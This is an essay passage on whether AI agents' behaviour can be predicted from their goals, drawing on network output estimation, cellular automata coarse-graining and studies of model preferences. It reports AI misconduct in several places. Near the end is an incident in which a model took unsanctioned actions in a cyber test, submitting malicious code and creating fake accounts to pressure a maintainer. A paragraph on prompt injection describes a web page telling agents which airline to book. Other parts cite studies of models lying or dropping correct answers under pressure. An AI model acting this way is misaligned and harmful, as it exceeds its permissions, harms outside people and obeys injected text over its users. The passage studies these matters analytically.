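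Many mismatches do not matter, though. One model may write "the lowest fare" where the other writes "the cheapest flight", and both then book the same seat. The small model could predict the seat correctly nearly every time while almost never reproducing the wording. This is a problem for the overall argument, because P3 infers autonomy from the claim that no calculation shorter than the whole run predicts what can be predicted from the agent's goals. A distilled model is a shorter calculation, consisting of arithmetic that does not mention goals, and it might predict the booking as well as a forecaster who reasons that the agent wants a cheap flight. P1 can therefore be true of exact outputs while P3's condition fails for the outcome people care about.

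### Averages and rare events

Researchers have beaten simulation outright at one task, predicting what a network does on average. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). These plain networks alternate between multiplying a list of n numbers by a table of weights and applying a simple function to each number separately. The researchers drew the weights at random and asked what the resulting network outputs on average when its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

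The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results, which gives an expected squared error of 1/N times the variance of a single run. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and derives the cumulants of each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, for which they are zero.

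Multiplying by the weights W changes the cumulants by an exact rule. For example, a layer's list of averages μ becomes Wμ, and its table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. The network then applies a simple function to each number, which distorts the distribution, so the method expands that function as a series and keeps the terms that matter up to a chosen order K. The expected squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

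The method's accuracy depends on how it truncates the series. Two different numbers in a layer of width n usually have a covariance of only about 1/√n, so truncating the terms that combine different numbers adds little error. A number's own variance stays large however wide the layer is, so the method has to handle terms that repeat the same number much more precisely. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as width increased.

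For a fixed depth, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² operations to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of ARC's method needs on the order of n/ε², which makes it n times faster, up to a constant factor. The proof applies to polynomial functions and to squared errors no larger than about 1/n², a level that takes roughly n² runs to reach by sampling. The experiments used ReLU, a standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and treated the average of 2³⁴ sample runs as the true average.

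ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, on networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. In the best cases, it needed less than a hundredth of the operations to reach the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method was often slower than sampling in clock time, because the researchers had made no serious attempt to tune the code for the hardware.

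The method of Wu and colleagues did best on rare events. They made the network output 1 when its final value passed a high threshold and 0 otherwise, so that its average output was the small probability of passing the threshold. Sampling with N runs gives almost no information about probabilities well below 1/N, because the event will probably never occur in the sample. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, their method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695.

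This is a clear counterexample to the idea that one can find out what a network does only by running it, but the method saves computation only compared with many runs. Its crudest version takes about as much computation as one run, and tracking covariances already takes as much as roughly n runs. The method predicts a fact about the whole distribution of outputs with less computation than it would take to sample enough of them, so the result does not undercut P1's claim about a single answer.

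The bigger limitation is that the weights were random. Activations in a random network stay close to Gaussian, but training can change this by making particular high-order cumulants large. ARC used its estimates to train one small MLP to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples. Large language models are trained, much deeper than these networks, and built around attention.

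### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to extend the result to all networks. Its *Competing with sampling* states the conjecture behind this hope, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network architecture should have an estimator, and every setting of the weights should have an explanation of their structure that is at most on the order of the length of the weights. Given the explanation, the estimator should predict average outputs at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. It means roughly that the estimator derives its estimate from how the network works, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. To stop the explanation from simply containing the answer, the principle requires accurate estimates on average over many randomly chosen questions about the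 network.

Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent things go wrong, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each probability separately from a few million runs and multiply the three estimates.

The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts have no structure behind them. Suppose a program's output depends on ten bits of its input, and the 1,024 possible cases are effectively random. An estimator with time to check 512 of them can do only slightly better than 512 random samples. This leftover randomness is the closest thing to irreducibility in ARC's account, since the only option is to compute the cases one by one.

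Even if the principle were proved, P1 would still largely hold for single answers, because the principle allows the estimator as much time as the sampling would take. A proof would show that running a network has no special advantage for learning about its general behaviour. ARC is some way from a proof. In a later overview, it states the principle for the average case, says it has not yet fully understood any non-trivial problem in which the weights have learned structure, and lists realistic inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, among the problems that remain.

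The overview also describes an obstacle from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone hid a network's workings like this, analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless, which is why ARC wants to watch the structure form during training. An obfuscated program is usually much slower than the original, so the original is a shorter calculation with the same outputs, but the observer cannot find it. Years of failed searching would therefore not establish P1, the claim that no essentially shorter method exists, because such a method could exist and be well hidden.

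### Long runs, and whether training removes shortcuts

An agent that works for days produces a long chain of tokens, each computed from the ones before. Computing the exact chain takes one forward pass per token, and extra processors help little because each pass needs the result of the previous one. Approximations that use less compute lose accuracy because a wrong token becomes part of the next input. ARC expects even the average behaviour of random recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly to their own output, to be much harder to estimate than that of random MLPs, because reusing weights allows far more structure to arise by chance.

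In *The Dragon Hatchling*, a 2025 paper that proposes a brain-inspired language model, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues argue that most reasoning models and agents could carry out any computation if allowed to run without limit, so users should treat them with the caution they would apply to a computer program of unknown origin and purpose. They also hope for a theory of very large networks, like the physics of gases, that would forecast typical behaviour over long runs from tests on short ones. These views are compatible because a statistical forecast can succeed even when the exact sequence of tokens cannot be predicted.

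The same paper gives a general reason to expect networks to be irreducible, under the heading "No Easy Simulation". A system that has learned to compute something has probably settled on a method that takes the least computation. If an easier process could approximate that method, the system would have learned the easier process instead, so no easier simulation should exist. Kosowski and colleagues illustrate this with a network of electrical resistors. A system learning to calculate the currents would learn to solve the equations of Ohm's law rather than simulate individual electrons.

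The argument assumes that learning minimises effort, but ordinary training minimises error instead. A dense network's size is fixed in advance, and it performs two operations per weight on every token, easy or hard. Training does not reward a network for leaving half its weights idle, even if it could do its job with the other half. The pressure for smaller models comes from engineers, who choose the size and use distillation. When a smaller model matches a larger one on some task, that is evidence that the larger one used more computation than the task needed.

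*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) reviews work by Sussillo and Barak, who searched trained recurrent networks for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged, and studied how nearby states move. On tasks such as remembering whether a bit was last switched on or off, generating a sine wave, or making a decision that depends on context, the high-dimensional system followed a few simple low-dimensional patterns. Networks trained on the same task had very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A sine wave can be tracked with only two numbers, so a network with hundreds of units that produces one does far more arithmetic than the task requires, and training did not remove the excess. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026) cites evidence of significant redundancy in the high-dimensional activity recorded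 from brains as well.

These were simple tasks, and a defender of Kosowski and colleagues could say that language leaves little slack. That may be right, but the argument would then depend on how hard language is, not on the general claim that learning removes shortcuts. Researchers have to measure the remaining slack for each model and each kind of output.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It argues that a complete set of human-readable rules for a language model would be an expert system, a program of hand-written if-then rules, and that no such set exists because expert systems are much weaker than language models. But the weakness of the rule sets that people wrote in the 1980s shows little about all possible rule sets, including ones far too long to write by hand. Readability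 is also separate from the amount of compute a predictor needs. A predictor could use a tenth of the model's compute and still mean nothing to a human reader, as a distilled network does.

### Running a second copy

Running a copy of a network predicts its output exactly, for any input and any length of run, and requires no theory. If the copy runs on faster hardware, or starts earlier on the same prompt, it produces the answer before the original does. Speculative decoding can put the copy further ahead, but this takes extra operations.

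If the software draws tokens at random, the copy needs the same random numbers as the original. Without them, each run of the copy gives one possible answer, and many runs give an estimate of the probabilities. The copy also needs to round numbers in the same way. Cankaya's bit-for-bit matches came from identical set-ups. A faster chip of another type may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one is chosen, and the original and the copy then continue from different texts.

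To predict an agent that acts on the world, a copy must reproduce the agent's arithmetic and also receive the same inputs. A copy of the booking agent goes wrong if a fare changes between the original's visit to an airline site and its own. If the original buys the last seat, the copy cannot buy it too. The predictor therefore has to record the sites or simulate them, and the resources this takes count toward the total needed for prediction.

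Low-level prediction is feasible in a way that predicting the weather a year ahead is not. A server does the arithmetic for a 1,000-token answer within seconds, and the agent's operator pays for it every time a user sends a request. Low-level prediction is infeasible only in the sense that nobody knows how to get the exact answer with less computation than running the network takes.

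## How coarse descriptions can be simple when the details are not

Computational irreducibility is a claim about a system's full detailed state, so there may still be a shortcut for predicting a rougher description. For example, the gas molecules in a room move chaotically, but the gas's pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple law pV = nRT, as Sornette (2025) notes in *Mastering Uncertainty*. Similarly, someone who asks only which flight the booking agent will choose does not need every token of its answer.

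A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. It is useful for prediction only if the coarse states follow a rule of their own. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on cellular automata, where the answer is exact. Let f_A be one step of an automaton's rule, and let C be a coarse-graining that replaces each block of cells with one coarse cell. A second rule, f_B, describes the coarse cells correctly if, for every starting row a(0) and every t,

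C( f_A^(T·t) (a(0)) ) = f_B^t ( C(a(0)) ).

The exponents count how many times to apply a rule, and T is the number of detailed steps in one coarse step. On the left, we run the detailed rule and then simplify the result. On the right, we simplify the starting row and then run the coarse rule. If the two sides always agree, anyone who wants only the coarse picture can skip running the detailed rule.

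### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and its two neighbours, read left to right, are 001, 100 or 111, with 1 for black, and white otherwise. The resulting pattern looks random, and the rule may be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and replaced each block with 1 if all three were black and 0 otherwise. When the coarse row updates once for every three steps of the original, it follows rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black at the previous step.

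We can check this by hand. Suppose three adjacent cells are black, and call the five cells that determined them a, b, c, d and e. Then abc, bcd and cde must each be 001, 100 or 111. If abc is 001, then bcd starts with 01, which never gives black. If abc is 100, then bcd must be 001, so cde starts with 01 and fails too. So abc is 111, which forces d and then e to be black. Three adjacent black cells therefore need five black cells one step earlier, seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Conversely, nine adjacent black cells always produce seven, then five, then three. Those nine cells are the block itself and the blocks on either side, so a coarse cell is 1 exactly when all three coarse cells above it were 1.

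Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a coarse cell is 1 after t coarse steps if the 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were all 1 at the start. A predictor can find out whether a particular block will be all black after 3,000 detailed steps by checking at most 6,003 starting cells, stopping at the first white one. Simulating the details takes about nine million cell updates.

But all we can learn about rule 146 from the coarse rule, rule 128, is how solid black regions shrink. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black, and after one coarse step the proportion falls to one in 512. The coarse picture soon turns almost entirely white while the detailed pattern goes on changing.

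### The search through 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to do the same for all 256 elementary rules. They computed what each block of N cells becomes after N steps, given the block and its two neighbours. They then looked for consistent ways to merge block patterns, meaning that if two sets of three blocks look the same after merging, their results must too. There are 65,534 non-trivial ways to merge the patterns of four-cell blocks into two colours, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for seven-cell blocks. In a second type of search, they merged just two patterns and then made only the further merges needed for consistency, which can leave a coarse rule with dozens of colours.

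They found a coarse version of 240 rules but failed for the other 16, which were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Rule 154 produces fairly simple patterns, so the failures are not limited to rules that look complicated. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they lacked the computing power to find coarse versions of these 16. The table for a large block has a huge number of entries, but a short program can generate it from the original eight-entry rule, so the table is full of regularities. In their experiments with randomly generated rules, a consistent merge existed more often when the table was more regular.

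Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a faster method to search for every reduction from one elementary rule to another in blocks of up to seven cells. They still found none for the same 16 rules, and whether those rules can be coarse-grained remained open. Rule 30, the standard candidate for irreducibility, therefore has no known coarse description of this kind.

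Some of the 240 successes are also trivial. Rule 110, which is universal, reduces to rule 0, under which every cell turns white immediately. This works because rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, although the starting row may contain it. If we mark a block of five cells with 1 when it shows this pattern and with 0 otherwise, every coarse cell is 0 from the first coarse step onwards. The coarse rule is exactly right, but it predicts only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Sornette (2008) greatly overstates this result in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, citing it as evidence that irreducibility does not hamper physics and describing rule 110 as becoming "a much simpler predictable system" when coarse-grained.

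Israeli and Goldenfeld give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik. When its cells are grouped in blocks of two, it reduces to a four-colour rule under which every cell keeps its colour, and the coarse cells record three kinds of lasting structure in the original. Albert and Culik left some entries of the rule table blank, and the reduction depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in. Still, the example shows that a system with undecidable long-run behaviour can have a predictable coarse description that still carries some information.

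### Irrelevant and relevant details

A merge can discard two kinds of information. One kind is irrelevant to the automaton itself, because two block patterns lead to the same later blocks whatever the neighbouring blocks are. Under rule 146, the 64 patterns of six cells include two such pairs, so 62 coarse colours are enough. For rule 110 in blocks of 12, merges of this kind remove 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns. These merges lose nothing that affects long-run behaviour, so the coarse rule can reproduce all of that behaviour and is just as complex as the original.

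The reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant details. If we change one cell in a block that is not all black, and the block still isn't all black, the change can spread through the detailed pattern without limit. But the coarse pattern stays the same, because every block the change alters keeps the same coarse value.

In such cases, Israeli and Goldenfeld write, "redundant" becomes a subjective term, since it depends on which aspects of the detailed behaviour we want to keep. The discarded details are redundant if we want to follow solid black regions, but not if we want to count black cells. This matters for predictability because only a merge that discards relevant details can turn a complex rule into a simple one.

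The observer's choice is limited, however, because most merges are inconsistent. Suppose we label each block of three cells under rule 146 by its majority colour. An all-white row stays white. A row with a single black cell in the middle of a block also starts with only white-majority blocks, but three steps later that block has two black cells. The two rows start with the same coarse description but have different coarse futures, so no rule based only on majority colours can predict both.

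### Closure in systems with chance

A coarse description is closed if its current state determines its later states without the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld's equation is the version of this condition for deterministic systems. When chance is involved, the current coarse state has to determine the probabilities of later coarse states.

The standard mathematical setting is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. A chain is lumpable if we can group its states so that the groups also form a Markov chain. It is strongly lumpable if this works for all starting probabilities, which requires all the states in a group to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. If it works only for certain starting probabilities, the chain is weakly lumpable.

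Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Software in the natural world* with the Ehrenfest model of a gas, in which n molecules are split between two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, regardless of which molecules they are. The count is therefore closed, meaning that the probabilities for its next value depend only on its current value. With 40 molecules there are about 10¹² arrangements but only 41 possible counts, and a simulation of the count alone is exact.

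The count is only approximately closed if one molecule is sticky and moves half as often as the others when picked. With 40 molecules, 20 of them on the left, and q = 1, the count falls with probability 0.5 if the sticky molecule is on the right and 0.4875 if it is on the left. The count's next change therefore depends slightly on the sticky molecule's position, which the count does not record.

Rosas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of closure for a detailed process X and a coarse process Z.

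Informational closure means that the details do not improve predictions of the coarse future. If I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, the condition is

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Causal closure concerns control over Z. We can group detailed histories by the forecast they lead to for Z, and group coarse histories the same way. Z is causally closed if the two groupings match. In that case, anyone who can set Z has as much control over its future as they could get by setting the details.

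Computational closure holds if merging states of the simplest machine that generates the detailed process gives the simplest machine that generates the coarse process. We can then find a theory of the coarse level by simplifying the theory of the detailed level.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure when Z depends only on the present detailed state. Computational closure does not imply the other two, because a computationally closed description may leave out something that affects its own future. Rosas and colleagues warn that causal closure guarantees the results of interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

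A closed description need not be interesting. A variable that is pure noise is closed, because the details do not help to predict it. Rosas and colleagues separate trivial cases from interesting ones by the size of the machine. Under rule 150, with the cells arranged in a ring, each black cell affects three new cells, so the number of black cells stays odd or stays even. That property stores one bit about the starting row, and its machine needs two states. Under rule 60 the number is always even after the first step, so the machine needs only one state and the property is computationally trivial. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 is trivial in the same way. *Emergence*, a 2025 review of the subject across several sciences, finds it unclear how any of the three closures relates to novelty, which some definitions of emergence require.

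One of their examples is a neural network. A Hopfield network stores patterns of on and off (+1 and −1) in the connections between its units. If pᵢ is unit i's value in a stored pattern, the connection between units i and j is the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all the stored patterns, divided by the number of units. Unit j's input is the sum over i of this connection times unit i's state, and rearranging the sum gives

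input to unit j = Σ (value of unit j in the pattern) × (overlap of the network's present state with the pattern),

where the sum runs over the stored patterns. The inputs fix the probabilities of the next state, so the overlaps are all we need to predict later overlaps. A network with 1,000 units and five stored patterns has a closed description with five numbers. This works because the formula for the connections uses only those five patterns. Training gives a language model no such guarantee.

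### How far the choice of coarse variable is subjective

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore ask whether coarse variables such as temperature are objective or only reflect an observer's ignorance. They argue that if these variables reflected only ignorance, an ice cube would melt because someone had become sufficiently ignorant of it. But a gas has several good descriptions at different levels of detail, and nothing in its dynamics makes one of them the right one.

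Shalizi and Moore argue that observers start with the quantities they can measure and care about, which is a subjective choice. If these do not predict their own future, observers add whatever else is needed. For example, the position of an object moving at a constant speed does not predict its next position, but position and velocity together do. Shalizi and Moore show that, once the starting quantities are chosen, the dynamics determine a unique coarsest set of states that predicts those quantities as accurately as their whole history could. Israeli and Goldenfeld endorse this view in their longer paper, since an automaton's rule fixes which merges are consistent and the observer chooses among them.

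Shalizi and Moore also propose that a coarse level emerges from a finer one when prediction at the coarse level is more efficient, meaning that a larger share of the information in the state is useful for prediction. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, they calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87 per cent, carry information about the energy a millisecond later. For the full molecular state, only about half of the information is useful for prediction, even over a nanosecond.

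A goal-level description that met these conditions would give some support to the ontological conclusion, C2. Whether a set of coarse states is closed does not depend on anyone's computing power, so Laplace's demon would have to agree that these states are closed, though it could disagree that they were the ones worth asking about.

### Whether a network's goals are closed

For the booking agent, the detailed state is the whole text so far, because with fixed weights the text determines the probability of each possible next token. A goal-level description replaces that text with a summary such as "wants the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon and has seen two fares". Closure requires that any two texts with the same summary give the same probabilities for the agent's next action and goal, as long as the web pages the agent reads also have the same goal-level description.

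Under rule 146, the discarded details never affect the coarse cells, but in a language model a few omitted words can change the goal. Suppose one user asks for the cheapest Friday flight and another asks for the same but adds, "I'm so tired of travelling." Someone might reasonably summarise both requests in the same way, yet the model may take the remark as a reason to prefer a direct flight. Or suppose a web page lists the usual fares and also contains a sentence telling AI agents to book a particular airline. A summary of the fares leaves that sentence out, but an agent that obeys it now has a different goal. Attackers exploit this deliberately, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

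The forecaster can add the missing detail to the summary, as Shalizi and Moore recommend, and repeat this whenever another detail turns out to matter. This eventually produces a closed description, because the full text is closed. But the description may need almost as many distinctions as the text does, and then it is hardly simpler than the text. A short description of a network's goals is therefore at best approximately closed. It may still predict very well for ordinary requests, short tasks and broad kinds of action, much as the count of molecules still predicts well when one of them is sticky.

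### Measuring the leak

Omitted details can leak from the low level to the high level by influencing the coarse future, and there are at least two ways to measure this leak. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) defines a "macroscopic closure error", the distance between the result of running the details and then simplifying, and the result of simplifying and then running the coarse rule. For the booking agent, we could measure this by running it on many requests, summarising what it did, and comparing the summaries with forecasts made from its goals alone. A large error may mean that the details leak, or that the forecaster is wrong about what an agent with those goals would do.

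The equation for informational closure avoids this problem because it involves no forecaster. The leak is the difference between its two sides, the number of bits that the details add to a prediction from the goals. Suppose two wordings of a request are equally common and have the same goal-level summary. With one wording the agent books the cheapest flight 98 per cent of the time, and with the other 78 per cent. Someone who knows only the goal expects the agent to book it 88 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty about each booking. Knowing the wording reduces this to 0.45 bits on average, so the leak is about 0.08 bits.

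The result depends on what we count as a detail. If the software always picks the likeliest token, the full text and the web pages determine the booking, and all 0.53 bits are leak. If it draws tokens at random, some of the uncertainty comes from chance, unless we count the random numbers among the details. Both measures also require someone to label the goal before the agent acts. If we infer the goal from what the agent did, it will seem to predict the action perfectly, whatever the network is like.

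Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, mainly because the machines it compares can be very large. Nobody could list all the texts a language model might receive, so any estimate would come from a sample, which could miss a rare phrase with a large effect.

The leak also depends on how far ahead we predict. Small chances of diversion add up over many actions, as mismatched tokens do over a long answer, but the user's request stays in the text and can bring a diverted agent back to its goal. We therefore can't infer the leak over a week from a measurement over one action.

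## What goal-level prediction delivers and what it costs

According to P2, goal-level prediction takes little computation and is often right. Whether this is true depends on what the forecaster wants to know, as in chess.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Predicting a system from its goals means taking Dennett's intentional stance, which treats the system as a rational agent. The system doesn't have to plan ahead. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without the program's usual search through future moves. The goal of winning at Go takes far fewer words to state than a mechanical description of the network, which is mostly a long list of weights.

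Now let a strong chess engine play a novice. An onlooker who barely knows the rules can be almost certain that the engine will win, yet be unable to name one of its moves. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. If the engine's rating is D points higher, its expected score (1 for a win, ½ for a draw) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 0.99 for a gap of 800 points and 0.99999 for a gap of 2,000.

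In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to be confident that Garry Kasparov will win a chess game without being able to predict his moves. A weak player would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky answers that the confidence is about the final position, which will very probably be one of the many that count as wins for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that they will arrive. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city, but does not have to know where the journey starts.

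Forecasting only the result of a chess game covers very little of what happens in it. Suppose the engine has three equally plausible moves at each of 40 turns. Its moves then carry about 63 bits of information, and knowing whether it won, drew or lost provides at most 1.6 of them. A forecaster can also use the engine's goal to predict a move when the best one is obvious, such as taking an undefended queen. Otherwise the forecaster has to find the best move, which for a strong engine takes roughly another strong engine. So goal-level prediction takes little computation mainly when many routes lead to the same outcome and the forecaster predicts only that outcome.

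One reader of the essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, though nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another replied that the odds at each bumper are enough to show that the ball will drop, whereas nobody can predict Kasparov's win without knowing that he is trying to win. This is too strong, because a complete list of the odds of every move in every position would also give the odds of the result. But that list would be astronomically longer than the statement that he is trying to win.

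### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this contrast into a calculation. They describe the same behaviour in two ways, as the work of a "device", which reacts to its inputs by fixed rules or odds, and as the work of an "agent", which mostly takes the best available action for some goal. Each description assigns a probability to the observed actions. If the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

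P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices.

The test world is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. An agent makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averages over ε from 0 to 1.

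In a small case worked out with their formulas, a system makes six moves to the right along a corridor one cell wide. It then turns into a side passage, although the corridor ahead is clear, and makes six moves up. The red balloon is further along the passage, and at each step only one move is best for reaching it.

All 12 moves were best moves for an agent that wants the red balloon, and (1 − ε)¹² averages 1/13 over all values of ε. The red balloon is one of four equally likely goals, so A is at least 1/4 × 1/13 = 1/52.

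For devices, the calculation takes each situation separately. If the system met a situation n times and made the four possible moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, the average probability is

3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!.

The system went right six times and up once when the cell ahead was clear and its last move was to the right (counting the first step as such a case), which gives 1/840. It went up all five times when the cell ahead was also clear but its last move was up, which gives 1/56. So D is 1/840 × 1/56, or 1/47,040.

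The behaviour is about 900 times more probable under the agent description than under the device description, so the probability that the system is an agent is 99.9 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the turn, which is likely if the system is heading for the red balloon but unlikely if it is a device that has gone straight on six times in the same situation.

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the agent description did better by a factor of about 940 when a system went straight to a balloon, while the device description did better by a factor of more than 200 million when the system ran in circles for 25 steps. Another system headed for one balloon and changed course for a second before arriving. It looked like a device until the agent description allowed for changes of goal, and then it looked like an agent. The result therefore depends on which goals the forecaster includes,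 and a system pursuing a goal outside the list may look like a device.

Scoring an agent description requires solving a planning problem for each goal by working out the best move from every cell. This is easy for a small grid and very hard for chess. Orseau and colleagues discuss how to account for this computation. If they penalise devices for computing time but don't penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. If they penalise neither, a device can contain a general planning program together with the goal, so its description is longer than the agent's by at most the length of that program. The agent description can then win by at most a fixed margin, however long anyone watches. On this definition, describing a system by its goals has a large advantage only for observers with limited computing time, which fits the epistemic conclusion, C1, better than the ontological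 one, C2.

### Preferences that predict choices but not effort

Researchers have no short list of possible goals for a language model, so they usually infer its preferences from many choices and then test whether those preferences predict anything else.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. They fitted a numerical utility to each outcome, so that the higher an outcome's utility was relative to the alternative's, the more likely a model was to choose it. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

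They then tested whether the same utilities predicted effort. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in one version and low in the other. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after the models were simply urged to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons, so the models could have done better work.

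The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar split. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose the one they preferred from every pair among 72 possible donation recipients. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' advice to users about where to donate, which is not very surprising because the two questions are nearly the same. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less.

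But the preferences had little effect on the models' work. When a correct answer to a reading question would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear effect. The model with the clearest effect was 88.9 per cent accurate for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent accurate for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks, in which the models used tools, though the tests could have missed a small one.

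A defender of goal-level prediction can reply that these models have a stronger goal, which is to do the user's task as well as possible. Slama and colleagues suggest something similar. That goal would explain why the prizes made no difference, but it fits less well with the effect of an exhortation. A goal chosen after the results are in counts as a success for P2 only if it then predicts something new.

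Goal-level forecasts may improve as models become more capable. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them. Preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. The goal a designer gives a model can still be a poor basis for a forecast. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of predicting the decisions of models that play games under assigned personas. Preferences fitted to the models' actual play, together with their typical mistakes, predicted new decisions better than the preferences the researchers had intended. The advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for mistakes in both cases.

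### Asking the model what it would do

Asking a model about itself would take much less work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure and breaking an airline's booking rules. They measured how often each model showed a given behaviour in various situations, then scored forecasts of those rates by correlation, where 1 means the forecasts tracked the differences between situations perfectly and 0 means they did not track them at all.

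| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's stated values, where the situation sets two of them against each other | 0.09 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
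| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

One evaluation measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user insisted it was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would never do so on any subject, but it did. Models generally forecast better behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general, with predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower.

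The best method in the table does not query the model or refer to goals. It works because models find many of the same situations difficult or tempting. It failed on the test of airline rules, where models differ most from one another. Its correlation there was −0.09, but the models' forecasts about themselves were hardly better. For these behaviours, then, an agent-level description obtained by asking the agent predicts less well than plain statistics.

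There is some evidence that models can learn to predict themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* describes an experiment in which four models were trained further on records of their own behaviour. They became better at forecasting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their earlier selves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a related dispute. A model trained to predict itself does better than other models trained to predict it, which some researchers take as a sign of privileged access. Others reply that models are best at predicting similar models, and a model is most similar to itself.

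### A model that attacked while answering that it should not

Forecasting from a model's stated judgements failed strikingly in July 2026, when AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

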